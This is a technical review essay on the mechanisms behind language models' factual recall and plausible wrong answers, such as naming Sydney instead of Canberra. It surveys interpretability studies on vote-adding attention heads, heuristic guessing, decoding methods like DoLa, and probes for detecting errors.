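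Adding votes usually works because the right answer gets votes for matching both the subject and the requested type. Chughtai and colleagues compare this to testing whether a number is divisible by six by giving it one point if it is divisible by two, another if it is divisible by three, and then subtracting 1.5. Only multiples of six score above zero, though neither test alone would identify them. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a similar scheme in a theoretical one-layer model, where one head promotes every answer of the requested type and another filters out those that don't belong to the subject.

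Pythia's near misses also matched either the type of answer requested or the subject of the question. For the question of which country the Colosseum is in, Pythia ranked Italy first, Albania second and Rome third. Albania is a country unrelated to the Colosseum, and Rome is the city where the Colosseum stands.

The relation votes for capitals were also rather indiscriminate. For the prompt about England, the most important relation head favoured London, Paris and Madrid, but also Mumbai, Philadelphia and Chicago. The MLP layers favoured Budapest and Oslo, along with Birmingham and Cincinnati. Part of the effect of the word "capital" is therefore to support cities in general, which would include Sydney.

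### How Sydney could beat Canberra

The votes in this table are invented, but they show how adding votes could produce the Sydney error. The last column adds two points for Canberra from a component that responds to this exact fact.

| City | Votes from "Australia" | Votes from "capital" | Total | Probability | Probability with two more points for Canberra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | **49%** | 17% |
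| Canberra | 3 | 2 | 5 | 29% | **76%** |
| Melbourne | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 18% | 6% |
| London | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4% | 1% |

The probabilities come from the softmax. For Sydney, the calculation is

$$P(\text{Sydney})=\frac{e^{5.5}}{e^{5.5}+e^{5}+e^{4.5}+e^{3}}=\frac{244.7}{503.2}\approx 0.49$$

Only Canberra has substantial support from both sides, but Sydney scores half a point higher because of its strong association with Australia. Adding two points from the specific component puts Canberra ahead.

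If the model's memory of the fact were weaker, with the specific component giving Canberra only 0.3 points, Sydney would still lead by 44% to 36%. The model would then answer wrongly despite having stored the fact. This would be a recall failure, because the same component might contribute more in a more favourable setting, such as a passage that closely matches the training text, and Canberra would then win.

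The contributions in a real model may look different. The pattern for "Australia" that Neuronpedia lists in the smallest GPT-2 raises the score for Canberra slightly more than the score for Sydney, but it is only one of many contributions. Chughtai and colleagues also kept only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens, and for most of these it ranked first. Their results make this kind of error plausible, but they were not trying to explain errors, and nobody has yet observed a model making the Sydney mistake in this way.

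### Is being outvoted a form of substitution?

In the example, the model answers Sydney instead of Canberra because a strong general association with "Australia" outweighs weak evidence specific to the question. The model doesn't answer a second question, since "Australia" would add the same support for Sydney if the question were about the country's prime minister.

This can still count as substitution on the weak reading of the hypothesis. Sydney is a good answer to a question about famous Australian cities, making it more prominent would make the error more likely, and strengthening the model's memory of Canberra would remove the error. It does not count on the strong reading, because the model does not first work out which city is famous and then give that city as its answer. The target attribute still affects the answer but has too little weight.

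A defender of substitution could reply that the votes from "Australia" are the answer to an easier question, "What goes with Australia?" The disagreement would then be partly about wording. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) discusses a similar problem, in which the same multiplication inside a network can be read as detecting a pattern in the input or as recalling stored information. The mathematics doesn't determine which reading is right, so Beckmann suggests looking for a measurable property that would separate the two.

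Researchers could distinguish substitution from outvoting by comparing the gap between the logits of Sydney and Canberra when a model is asked for a famous Australian city and when it is asked for the capital. If the model has completely replaced the question about the capital with the one about a famous city, the gap will be the same. If it adds votes, the word "capital" will narrow the gap, though perhaps not enough for Canberra to win. In the invented example, "Australia" alone gives Sydney a lead of 2 points, and "capital" reduces this to 0.5.

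Adding a fixed set of votes would also explain the roughly constant shift towards driving in the car-wash experiment. But Li and colleagues measured only the models' outputs in that comparison, so other mechanisms could also have produced the shift.

The two mechanisms should also produce different wrong answers. A model that replaced "capital" with "famous city" would name only Australian cities, while one that adds votes would sometimes name a foreign capital. In the example, London accounts for about 6% of the wrong answers. The Americans who named Baghdad as the capital of Afghanistan made this kind of mistake.

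It seems best to treat outvoting as a rival to the strong reading and a possible mechanism behind the weak one. Outvoting also makes the distinction between recalling and guessing less clear, because general associations contribute to right answers as well as wrong ones. This doesn't settle whether researchers can tell a guess from a remembered fact inside a model.

### A function for finding capitals

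Another account of recall leaves more room for substitution in the strong sense. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) studied how the smallest GPT-2 names the capitals of 15 countries, using 15 wordings of the prompt. They found that two attention heads in the later layers copy the country's name to the last position. When the country is France, for example, "France" becomes prominent there first, and "Paris" overtakes it one layer later. Lv and colleagues compare this to a computer program that passes "France" to a function called "get_capital", and they attribute this function mostly to a late MLP layer.

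If models work this way, a wrong answer could come from applying the wrong function to the right country. A model that applied something like "get_main_city" to Australia would, fairly literally, be answering a different question. Lv and colleagues did not look for such cases. Their account also overlaps with the voting account, since one of the two heads could itself turn some country names into capitals.

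They also found that, in every model they examined, the final layer lowered the right answer's score and moved the prediction towards words common in the training text. They interpret this as a protection against overconfidence, because training heavily penalises confident predictions that are wrong. "Sydney" is more common than "Canberra", so the final layer might help it a little even if no question about fame is involved. This is speculative, because the researchers did not compare right answers with famous wrong ones.

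### Mixing up relations without an easier question

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) examined errors in very small artificial models. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 invented subjects. Each subject had 16 relations, and all the answers came from the same pool of 4,096.

Models that represented each token with at least 128 numbers learned every fact. The researchers then trained models with only 24, 32 or 48 numbers per token, which was too few. Between 78% and 84% of these models' errors were answers to a different relation about the right subject. A model choosing wrong answers at random would make that mistake only

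$$\frac{15}{4095}\approx 0.37\%$$

of the time, since 15 of the 4,095 possible wrong answers belong to the subject's other relations.

The researchers propose that a model stores all of a subject's answers on top of one another in the subject's representation, and a small MLP picks out the one that matches the relation. When the representation is too small, the answers overlap and the MLP can't separate them cleanly. With 48 numbers per token, the models divided their probability almost evenly between the right answer and the subject's other answers. Even when a model was wrong, the right answer typically ranked third out of 4,096.

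The Sydney error has this form. But these facts were random, so no answer was more famous than another and no relation was easier. So a model can err as if it had answered a different question, even when that question is no easier. In real models, a wrong answer that fits another relation is therefore weak evidence of attribute substitution unless the other relation is also easier.

How a model stores its facts also affects which errors it makes. When Ravfogel and colleagues kept the token representations fixed during training, 39% of the model's errors were of this type, compared with 84% in an ordinary model of similar accuracy.

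They leave open whether real language models make errors for the same reason, but they found one part of the mechanism in five real models, the largest with about 14 billion parameters. Using a simple linear calculation, they could often recover several of a subject's attributes, such as a person's birthplace and occupation, from the model's representation of that subject in the middle and later layers.

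### Newer and larger models

GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8b are old and very small by current standards, and size made a difference even within the Pythia family. In the version with 6.9 billion parameters, Chughtai and colleagues found a relation head that raised the score of basketball when the subject was Michael Jordan and of soccer when it was David Beckham, although it attended only to the words of the relation. Information about the player had already moved to those words. When the researchers blocked that route, the head raised the scores of the same sports whoever the player was. Relation heads in larger models may therefore be more specific to the subject, which would make the correct answer, Canberra, more likely.

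Later studies broadly support the three-step account, but the details vary between models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the causal tracing and knockout experiments on 17 models. In the GPT and Llama families, early MLP layers mattered most at the subject's last token, as Meng and colleagues had found. In models based on Alibaba's Qwen, early attention layers mattered more. The models they describe in most detail have only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced the original tracing results on Google's Gemma 2 2B. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) found that the subject and the relation reach the last position in about the same layers whether the prompt is in English or another language.

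Recall in larger models also appears to be redundant. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) examined how Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B complete sentences such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They looked for the smallest sets of layers that could process the name and still lead to "German". To test whether a layer was necessary, they fed it the numbers the model had computed for the same sentence about Bill Gates and checked whether the model still answered "German".

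Hochman and colleagues found that most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and that most could be retrieved through at least one other set of layers. The extra two points for Canberra in the invented example would therefore probably come from many places in a real model. The result also complicates experiments that remove a single component, because the model may reach the same answer by another path.

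The most direct evidence that larger models select among competing answers comes from facts that change over time. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". The answer is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020, so the model has to use the year to select between two clubs strongly associated with him.

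The researchers took the model's representation of the subject from a prompt about one year and inserted it into the same prompt about another year. This raised the logit of the first year's answer and lowered the logit of the second's, while answers for other years hardly changed. The model had therefore begun to favour one answer while processing the subject, which was possible because the year came before it. In "The capital of Australia is", the relation also comes before the subject, so the model may be able to favour Canberra earlier than in "Australia has the capital city of".

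Niwa and colleagues also found that the last position reads the year directly, and that this direct route's contribution adds to that of the route through the subject. This supports the idea that votes add up in models several times the size of GPT-2. However, they kept only prompts that the models answered correctly, so they could not determine what happens when a model answers with the wrong club.

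One way to find out is to check whether the model represents the relation. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained simple classifiers on the contributions of individual attention heads in four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. With five training examples of each relation, the classifiers identified which of five relations a sentence expressed about 90% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. If such a classifier still detected "capital" when a model answered "Sydney", outvoting would be a better explanation than a complete swap of questions.

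Some components support both the right answer and the tempting wrong one. *ADAG* (2026) uses software to group the parts of a model that contribute to an answer and to describe what each group does. For questions about the capital of the state containing a given city, it found groups that suppress the names of capitals. Another group promotes Salem and Augusta, the capitals of Oregon and Maine, but also Portland, the name of the largest city in both states.

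## Do educated guesses look different from remembered facts inside a model?

A model can get a fact right without having stored it. BERT, an early Google model, correctly gives French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais. But Jean is a typical French name, so the answer may be a guess from the name. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) reports BERT's answers for other French-speaking actors with less helpful names. BERT gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez, English for Annick Alane and Albanian for Orane Demazis.

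These errors fit the idea of attribute substitution well. The target attribute is the language a person speaks, and the heuristic attribute is the language their name suggests. Poerner and colleagues measured the heuristic attribute separately, as Kahneman and Tversky did with Tom W. They had BERT complete the sentence "Jean is a common name in the following language", and then the same sentence about Marais. If French was among the top three answers for either name, they dropped the question about Jean Marais from their test, because a right answer would prove little. However, they did not use these answers to predict BERT's mistakes.

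After all the removals, the smaller BERT model's average score fell from 29.2% to 20.2%. Most of the drop came from removing questions that contain their own answer, such as one about which company makes the Apple Watch. Removing questions with helpful personal names accounted for only about 2 points. But that filter applied to just seven kinds of question, and it removed 58% of the ones about native languages, so the average is a poor measure of how much BERT relies on names when they are relevant.

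The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) hid the subject of each question from the larger version of BERT, so that it had to predict, for example, where an unknown person was born. For more than half of the 41 kinds of fact they tested, the answers BERT favoured with the subject hidden had a correlation above 0.6 with those it favoured with the subject visible. For birthplaces, BERT tended to give the same few places whoever the question was about.

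In a second set of questions, every possible answer was right equally often. The five most common right answers covered only 8% of these questions, but BERT still gave one of its five most frequent answers to 52% of them. Its accuracy was 16.5%, compared with 30.4% on the standard set. Guessing may not explain the whole difference, because the second set also has more obscure answers, which BERT is less likely to have learned.

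One of their comparisons shows how misleading a good score can be. When the task was to say where people had worked, BERT was right 11% of the time with the wording "used to work in" and 40% of the time with "was born in". BERT scored better with the wrong question because the places it associates with births happened to match the common answers in the test.

In this kind of prompt bias, the subject has too little influence, whereas in the Sydney error the relation does. The subject still matters somewhat, though, since Cao and colleagues found that it had a moderate effect. Elazar and colleagues also mention the possibility that BERT picks whichever answer of the right type is most similar to the subject.

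### Four ways to complete a sentence

If a model can reach "French" either by remembering Jean Marais or by guessing from his name, the two routes might look different inside the network. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, developed a method called PrISM to find out. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, the version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, and to the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. PrISM sorts a model's completions by three criteria:

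1. **Is the model completing a fact?** The completion must be of the right type, such as a place name after "was born in". A word like "the" doesn't count.
2. **Is the answer confident?** It must be among the model's top three for at least five different wordings of the sentence.
3. **Does the answer rest on a surface cue instead of memory?** The researchers check whether the answer repeats part of the subject's name, whether the name suggests it, and whether the model also favours it when "He", "She" or "It" replaces the subject.

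For examples of heuristic answers, Saynova and colleagues used invented names from an online fantasy name generator. No model can have memorised the citizenship of Serok Nuvrome, so when GPT-2 XL confidently says he is Ukrainian, the answer must come from something else. The criteria for exact recall were the strictest, requiring that the answer be right, confident and free of detectable cues, and that the subject's Wikipedia page have enough visitors for the model to have probably learned about the subject. GPT-2 XL met these criteria on only 191 facts.

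The table gives an example of each case from GPT-2 XL. The last three columns show the results when the researchers repeated the causal tracing and attention knockout experiments described earlier.

| Case | Example | Where causal tracing finds the largest effect | Fall in probability when they block the subject | Fall when they block the other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | "Benjamin later joined a number of" → other | Late layers, last position | 7% | 50% |
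| Guess | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → Russia (right answer: Berlin) | Late layers, last position | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristic | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" → Ukraine | No clear place | Little or none | 20% |
| Exact recall | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → Singapore | **Middle MLP layers, subject's last token** | **80%** | 15% |

Exact recall depends heavily on the information the model has gathered about the subject. It is the only case in which the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token play the decisive role that Meng and colleagues found. Guesses depend more on the late layers at the last position, where the model predicts the next word.

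The evidence about heuristic answers is less direct, because causal tracing did not identify a decisive position for them. The researchers also translated what each layer adds into words. In the heuristic cases, the model's eventual answer very often ranked first in what the late MLP layers added at the last position, so the researchers infer that those layers produce the answer.

When Saynova and colleagues blocked the subject, answers that follow from the wording became more probable, which makes sense if the subject only interferes with them. Answers that follow from a name became only slightly less probable. This is harder to explain, since a guess based on a name requires the name, and the researchers say that it needs further analysis.

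They also trained a small classifier to identify the four cases from the causal-tracing results alone. It was right 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. With GPT-2 XL, it mistook about a fifth of the exact-recall examples for heuristic ones. The four cases differ on average, but the classifier is not accurate enough to establish how the model arrived at a particular answer.

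When the researchers mixed equal numbers of guesses, heuristic answers and exact recall, the average again peaked in the middle layers at the subject. So an experiment can appear to show how models remember facts even if two-thirds of its examples involve no remembering.

### How many known facts were guesses?

This matters because much of the research on recall uses a set of 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Saynova and colleagues flagged 510 of them, or 42%, as possible heuristic answers. The wording suggested the answer in 335 cases, a personal name in 155, and both in 20. One of the flagged facts is that Giuseppe Angeli is a citizen of Italy.

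A flag shows only that a shortcut to the answer was available. GPT-2 XL might know Angeli's nationality and also associate his name with Italy. The researchers count an answer as heuristic only if there is a surface cue and the model has probably not memorised the subject. Only 172 of the 510 flagged facts were about such obscure subjects, which is 14% of the whole set. The true number could be higher or lower, because page views are a rough guide to what a model has learned and the filters miss some cues. For example, GPT-2 XL connected the fictitious Nina Schopenhauer with philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer, but no filter caught this.

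These heuristics often work. Most people with Italian-sounding names probably speak Italian, so a model that guesses a person's language from their name will score well, and its right answers will look the same as remembered ones.

The invented names also limit what PrISM can show about substitution. Its exact-recall examples are about well-known subjects and its heuristic examples are about people who don't exist, so some of the internal difference may come from how familiar the subject is rather than how the model answers. And because Serok Nuvrome is invented, there was no correct citizenship for the heuristic answer to replace. A closer test would use real people like Daniel Ceccaldi. Researchers could find cases where a model answers "Italian" but can answer "French" in another setting, and then trace how it produced the wrong answer.

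### Too little knowledge or the wrong choice

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank questions about real subjects and sorted the wrong answers by their internal cause.

They examine what the MLP layers add at the subject's last token. If the right answer never ranks among the top 1% of tokens there, in any layer, the model seems to have gathered too little information about the subject. Otherwise, the information seems to be present, and the model must have failed to select it later. These selection failures made up 77.9% of the errors in Llama 2, 69.8% in Pythia and 32.7% in GPT-J.

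Errors of selection, in which the model has the right answer internally but outputs a competing one, fit substitution, while errors from too little knowledge fit the ignorance account. Yu and colleagues report that in many selection errors the model seems not to use the relation in the prompt and outputs something closely associated with the subject, sometimes even the subject itself. In one example, Llama 2 gives Chicago instead of Dallas as the place the singer Darrell Nulisch comes from.

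The 1% threshold is generous, though. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so the right answer only needs to rank in the top 320 at one of 32 layers. If the rankings were random and independent from layer to layer, it would do so with a probability of

$$1-0.99^{32}\approx 0.28$$

For GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the figure is 25%, not far below the 32.7% of its errors that count as failures of selection. This is only a rough benchmark because real layers are not independent. A city might also reach the top 320 simply because the model has begun to favour cities. The results for Llama 2 and Pythia are well above the benchmark, so they are better evidence that many errors happen when the right answer is among the model's top candidates.

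Yu and colleagues also measured how strongly each subject was associated with the right and wrong answers, by comparing the lists of numbers the model uses to represent their names. In errors of selection, the average association was 1.69 with the wrong answer and 1.17 with the right one. In errors from too little knowledge, the averages were 0.81 and 0.47. The wrong answer had the stronger average association in both groups, so this alone does not show which kind of error a model has made.

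Their causal experiment is more informative. They added noise to the subject's name until the model preferred the right answer to the wrong one. Then they copied parts of the model's internal activity from that run into the ordinary run to see which ones reduced the error. The most effective parts came from lower MLP layers at the subject for errors from too little knowledge, and from attention heads in the upper layers, just before the answer, for errors of selection.

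Adding noise to a subject's name could help a model answer a question about that subject if general associations with the subject make a wrong answer score higher than the right one. The noise would lower the wrong answer's score, and the right answer could then score highest without the model recalling anything better. The experiment therefore fits the additive account at least as well as it fits a swap of one question for another.

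### When a wrong answer looks like a memory

PrISM found clear internal differences between heuristic answers and recall, but *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* suggests that many plausible errors do not differ from recall in this way. It separated errors that rest on an association with the subject from other errors, and found that the model produces association-based errors through much the same internal process as right answers, with overlapping internal activity.

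Methods that try to detect false answers from this activity therefore did badly on errors of association. In the Llama model, their scores ranged from about 0.48 to 0.69. The score is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen true answer as more trustworthy than a randomly chosen false one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different errors. A model has no stored associations with Serok Nuvrome, so it can only guess from his name or the wording of the sentence. But it has many associations with Australia, and "Sydney" comes from the same stored information as "Canberra", so retrieving one may well look much like retrieving the other. The errors that best match the hypothesis may therefore be the hardest to recognise from inside the model.

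### Seattle, Olympia and a method for correcting the answer

If an easy answer appeared in the early layers and the right one only later, researchers could tell them apart by timing. DoLa, a method from Chuang and colleagues, is based on this idea. In their example, a model is asked for the capital of Washington state. Seattle is likely at every layer, while the probability of Olympia rises only in the later layers.

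DoLa rewards tokens whose probability has grown. It compares the final layer with an earlier one, chosen separately for each token as the layer whose predictions differ most from the final ones, and gives each candidate $t$ the score

$$F(t)=\log\frac{P_{\text{final}}(t)}{P_{\text{early}}(t)}$$

Suppose the final layer gives Seattle 50% and Olympia 30%, so the model would normally answer Seattle. If the early layer gave Seattle 50% and Olympia 3%, Seattle's probability has not changed, while Olympia's has grown tenfold. After a softmax over the two scores, Olympia gets 10/11, or 91%. DoLa considers only tokens whose final probability is at least a tenth of the most likely token's, so that unlikely words aren't chosen just because they rose from almost nothing.

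Chuang and colleagues tested this on four sizes of the original LLaMA, a Meta model from 2023. On TruthfulQA, their combined measure of truthful and informative answers rose by 12 to 17 percentage points. On FACTOR, where the model chooses among possible continuations of a text, the gain was 2 to 4 points. One of the errors that DoLa corrected looks a lot like substitution. When asked when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed, LLaMA gave the famous date, 4 July 1776. With DoLa, it gave the correct date, 2 August.

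The method has not worked nearly as well on other models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested ten models and found that a scoring error accounted for part of the original gain. On one measure of TruthfulQA, the smallest LLaMA had appeared to improve from 41% to 64%, but the correct figure was 52%. Of the nine other models, only Pythia improved clearly. Qwen 2 72B got worse, falling from 63% to 46%.

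They also found a likely reason. On TruthfulQA, the probabilities of right and wrong answers were both low in the early layers and began to rise at the same layer, so comparing with an early layer could not separate them. The pattern in the Seattle and Olympia illustration does not hold for models in general. Hu, Lepori and Franke found a similar pattern in OLMo-2 13B, but not in GPT-2 or Llama 3.1 405B.

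DoLa can also turn right answers into wrong ones. When Yu and colleagues applied it to Llama 2, the model correctly answered reworded versions of 27% of the Google search questions it had previously got wrong, but it kept only about 70% of its earlier right answers. A method that penalises answers for being likely in the model's earlier layers could easily penalise "Paris" for the capital of France.

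On Llama 3 8B, a newer model, step-by-step prompting helped more than DoLa, which compares layers. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) tried seven settings of a reimplemented DoLa. The best scored 60% on 200 TruthfulQA questions, compared with 61% for the model's ordinary answers and 73% with step-by-step prompting. The size of the gain from prompting is uncertain, because another model marked the answers and markers can differ widely. On the full set of questions, three markers gave the same ordinary answers scores of 61%, 51% and 39%.

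Da Silva and colleagues also tested function vectors, such as the one for capitals, and found that the vectors' effect varied widely across 36 models. Failing to find a "famous city" vector in a given model might therefore reflect only the limits of the method.

### Does a model store associations and facts separately?

A model might associate two names without encoding how they are related. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, trained several models on facts about invented places, such as that the capital of Andoria is Copperton. One version of the training text stated each fact in ten wordings, and the other only implied it. For example, an implicit passage might assign each of several cities a colour, with Copperton green, and then say that the capital of Andoria is green. In those passages, Copperton appears with Andoria no more often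 than the other cities do.

After either kind of training, Llama 3 8B answered every simple question correctly. But it was worse at using the facts after training on the plain statements, getting 58.2% of multiple-choice questions right, compared with 98.8% after training on the implied ones. On questions that combine two facts, the scores were 38.8% and 92.5%. The model trained on plain statements had apparently learned that the names belong together but not what connects them, since it was about as likely to write "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after "The capital city of Andoria is".

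The researchers undid the effects of the training a few layers at a time to find where the model stored this knowledge. When the model had trained on plain statements, it relied on its middle layers to answer simple questions. For multiple-choice questions, it relied on the lowest third of its layers, whichever text it had trained on. The researchers conclude that models store co-occurrence and factual association largely in different places.

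This complicates the condition that a model must have the right fact available. A model could write "Canberra" when the context favours it, because the name often appears with Australia, yet lack the knowledge needed to reject "Sydney". The fact would count as encoded, but both names would only be associations, and the model would output the stronger one.

The separation is not a fixed feature of the network. When the researchers allowed only the lowest third of the layers to change, the model still learned mostly co-occurrence from the plain statements, and its multiple-choice score was 51.2%. The experiment also used only 20 pairs of facts, which the models learned during brief extra training, whereas Canberra appears in a far greater variety of texts during pretraining.

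These layers don't match PrISM's neatly, because PrISM treats the middle layers as a sign of exact recall, whereas Zhang, Li and Wu found that they hold mere co-occurrence. Part of the conflict may come from which layers are called "middle". Meng and colleagues found the peak in GPT-2 XL at layer 15 of 48, which is just inside the lowest third. The experiments also measure different things, since PrISM traces the activity behind an answer and Zhang, Li and Wu located the changes made by training.

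### Evidence from newer models

Most of these findings come from models that date from 2019 to 2024 and are small by present standards. More recent work covers a wider range of models but addresses a slightly different question. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) examined 31 models that had to choose between an answer they had memorised and a conflicting one in the prompt. On questions about world capitals, the models' preference became readable mainly in the late layers.

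This fits the general picture of a late choice between competing answers, although here one answer comes from the prompt rather than from a guess. The study also found that just rephrasing the question could change the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points. A comparison of guesses and memories would therefore have to use the same wordings for both, or it might measure the effect of the wording instead.

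## Does a model register that its answer is doubtful, and can that correct it?

In Kahneman's account, substituting an easier attribute leads to a wrong answer only if the person's own checking fails to correct it. A language model that answers immediately has no separate stage for checking. Researchers have found part of the mechanism that determines whether it names a city or answers "I don't know". That part responds to whether the model recognises the subject of the question, but a model can recognise the subject without having the answer.

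### When a familiar name permits an answer

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, tested Google's Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Then they used *sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's internal activity into many patterns that are mostly inactive, and gave each pattern a score:

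$$s=f_{\text{unknown}}-f_{\text{known}}$$

Here $f$ is the share of entities in each group that activate the pattern. A score of 1 would mean that every unknown entity activates it and no known one does. Some patterns scored high on all four kinds of entity. One of them activates on the misspelt name "Michael Joordan" and on "Turquoise Submarine", a nonexistent Beatles song.

To test whether these patterns affect the model's behavior, Ferrando and colleagues strengthened or removed them in the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 while it answered 100 questions about unknown entities. With the "unknown" pattern strengthened, the model declined almost every time. With that pattern removed, it declined far less often than usual. Strengthening the "known" pattern reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent an answer, as it did for a question about a made-up player called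 Wilson Brown that the model normally declined. Strengthening the "unknown" pattern also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player.

These interventions were large, about twice the size of the existing residual stream at that point, and their effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. The patterns came from the model before any chat training, so teaching it to decline seems to have used a distinction it already had.

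Later experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, suggest that it refuses to answer by default. Patterns that promote an "I can't answer" reply are active in any conversation, and patterns for familiar names suppress them. Haiku did not recognise the name Michael Batkin and declined to say which sport he plays. When researchers strengthened the patterns for known names, it picked a sport, seemingly at random. This explanation is incomplete, though, because strengthening the patterns for unknown names was not enough to make Haiku decline a question about Michael Jordan.

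In the same experiments, Haiku made an error that the researchers had not induced. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Some of the patterns for known names were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them, Haiku declined to answer. It declined without any intervention when asked about a less famous researcher.

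The famous paper would be a good answer to "Name a well-known paper in Karpathy's field." But the experiment explains why Haiku answered at all better than it explains why Haiku chose that paper. It is also unclear whether Haiku could have named one of Karpathy's real papers in another setting, so it may have guessed because it didn't know any.

The check itself may involve a substitution. The mechanism seems to register whether the name is familiar, when it would be more useful to register whether the model has the requested fact. Familiarity is usually a good guide, for the same reason that recognising a city's name is a good guide to its size. But it does not prevent the Sydney error, because Australia is a very familiar subject and a check on the subject would let "Sydney" through as readily as "Canberra".

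### Confident errors about facts the model can state

A model could still have a second safeguard if its wrong answers came with low confidence. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) looked for confident errors on questions the model can answer correctly. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to more kinds of prompt.

The researchers began with questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six. They then asked the same questions in a different prompt, such as a hesitant request for help or an instruction to be accurate. Three small models from 2024 got between 3% and 14% of them wrong. Errors occurred even when the prompt asked for accuracy. After an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for the national animal of Greenland from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. After a similar instruction,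 Mistral 7B changed its answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific.

These are recall failures with plausible wrong answers. The Pacific, for example, would be a good answer if the question were which ocean is best known for its trenches. The models may have answered an easier question like that one, but this is only a guess, because the researchers did not ask them any easier questions.

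Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and how much the meaning of the answers varied when the model answered repeatedly. For each measure, they set the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the recall failures counted as certain by these cutoffs.

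An error could count as "certain" at a fairly low probability. In one setting with Mistral 7B, the cutoff was only 0.5, and about a fifth of the errors exceeded it. The chat version of the same model is a better example of certain errors, because about a fifth of its errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. Errors from Gemma 2 27B were at least as certain as those from the smaller 9-billion-parameter version.

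The confident errors also tended to recur across prompts. With Mistral 7B and questions from Google searches, the confident errors under two different prompts overlapped by 41%, compared with 14% for errors picked at random. Some of this overlap is expected, since a model is likely to repeat an answer it strongly favours when the wording changes, but it does rule out the idea that these errors are just noise.

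### Looking for a warning inside the model

A model's internal activity might contain signs of an error that don't show up in its output probabilities. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers, or *probes*, to predict from this activity whether a model's answer was right. The probes worked best at the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, a probe scored 0.85 for the chat version of Mistral 7B, compared with 0.75 for the best measure based on logits. (As before, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) For Llama 3 8B, the gap was smaller, with scores of 0.83 and 0.79.

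Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions, including those where the model mostly repeated a single wrong answer and occasionally gave the right one. Grouping the questions this way exaggerates the gain, because the model's usual answer to such questions is nearly always wrong, so choosing a different one can hardly lower accuracy. Still, the probe often chose the right answer even when the wrong one was far more common. The model's activity must therefore contain information about which answer is right, but this information has too little influence on the answer the model gives.

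That information isn't a general signal of truth. Probes trained on one task rarely beat the logits on another, although they transferred fairly well between similar tasks, such as two sets of factual questions. When the researchers trained probes to recognise different types of error, consistent errors were among the hardest, with scores of 0.59 to 0.67, while questions that drew many different answers were much easier, at 0.84 to 0.90. A model that substitutes one attribute for another should make consistent errors. These may be hard to recognise because, as *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* concludes, internal activity mainly reflects whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge, and much less whether the answer is true.

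*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) examines 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and proposes that the signal has two sources. One depends on information that flows from the question to the answer, and the other on the answer alone. The second might help detect an invented name, but it would presumably help little with Sydney, which is a real city and the right answer to many other questions.

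Hu and colleagues ran the hardest test of these methods, using questions that require a model to choose between two similar scientists. They tried several detectors on answers from Llama 3.1 8B. The last column covers only questions for which they had verified that the model had both facts it needed.

| What the detector uses | Score on all questions | Score where the model had both facts |
|---|---|---|
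| Uncertainty (three methods) | 0.53–0.58 | 0.52–0.59 |
| Internal activity (three methods) | 0.57–0.66 | 0.57–0.73 |
| The scientists' full profiles (comparing both) | **0.99** | **0.93** |

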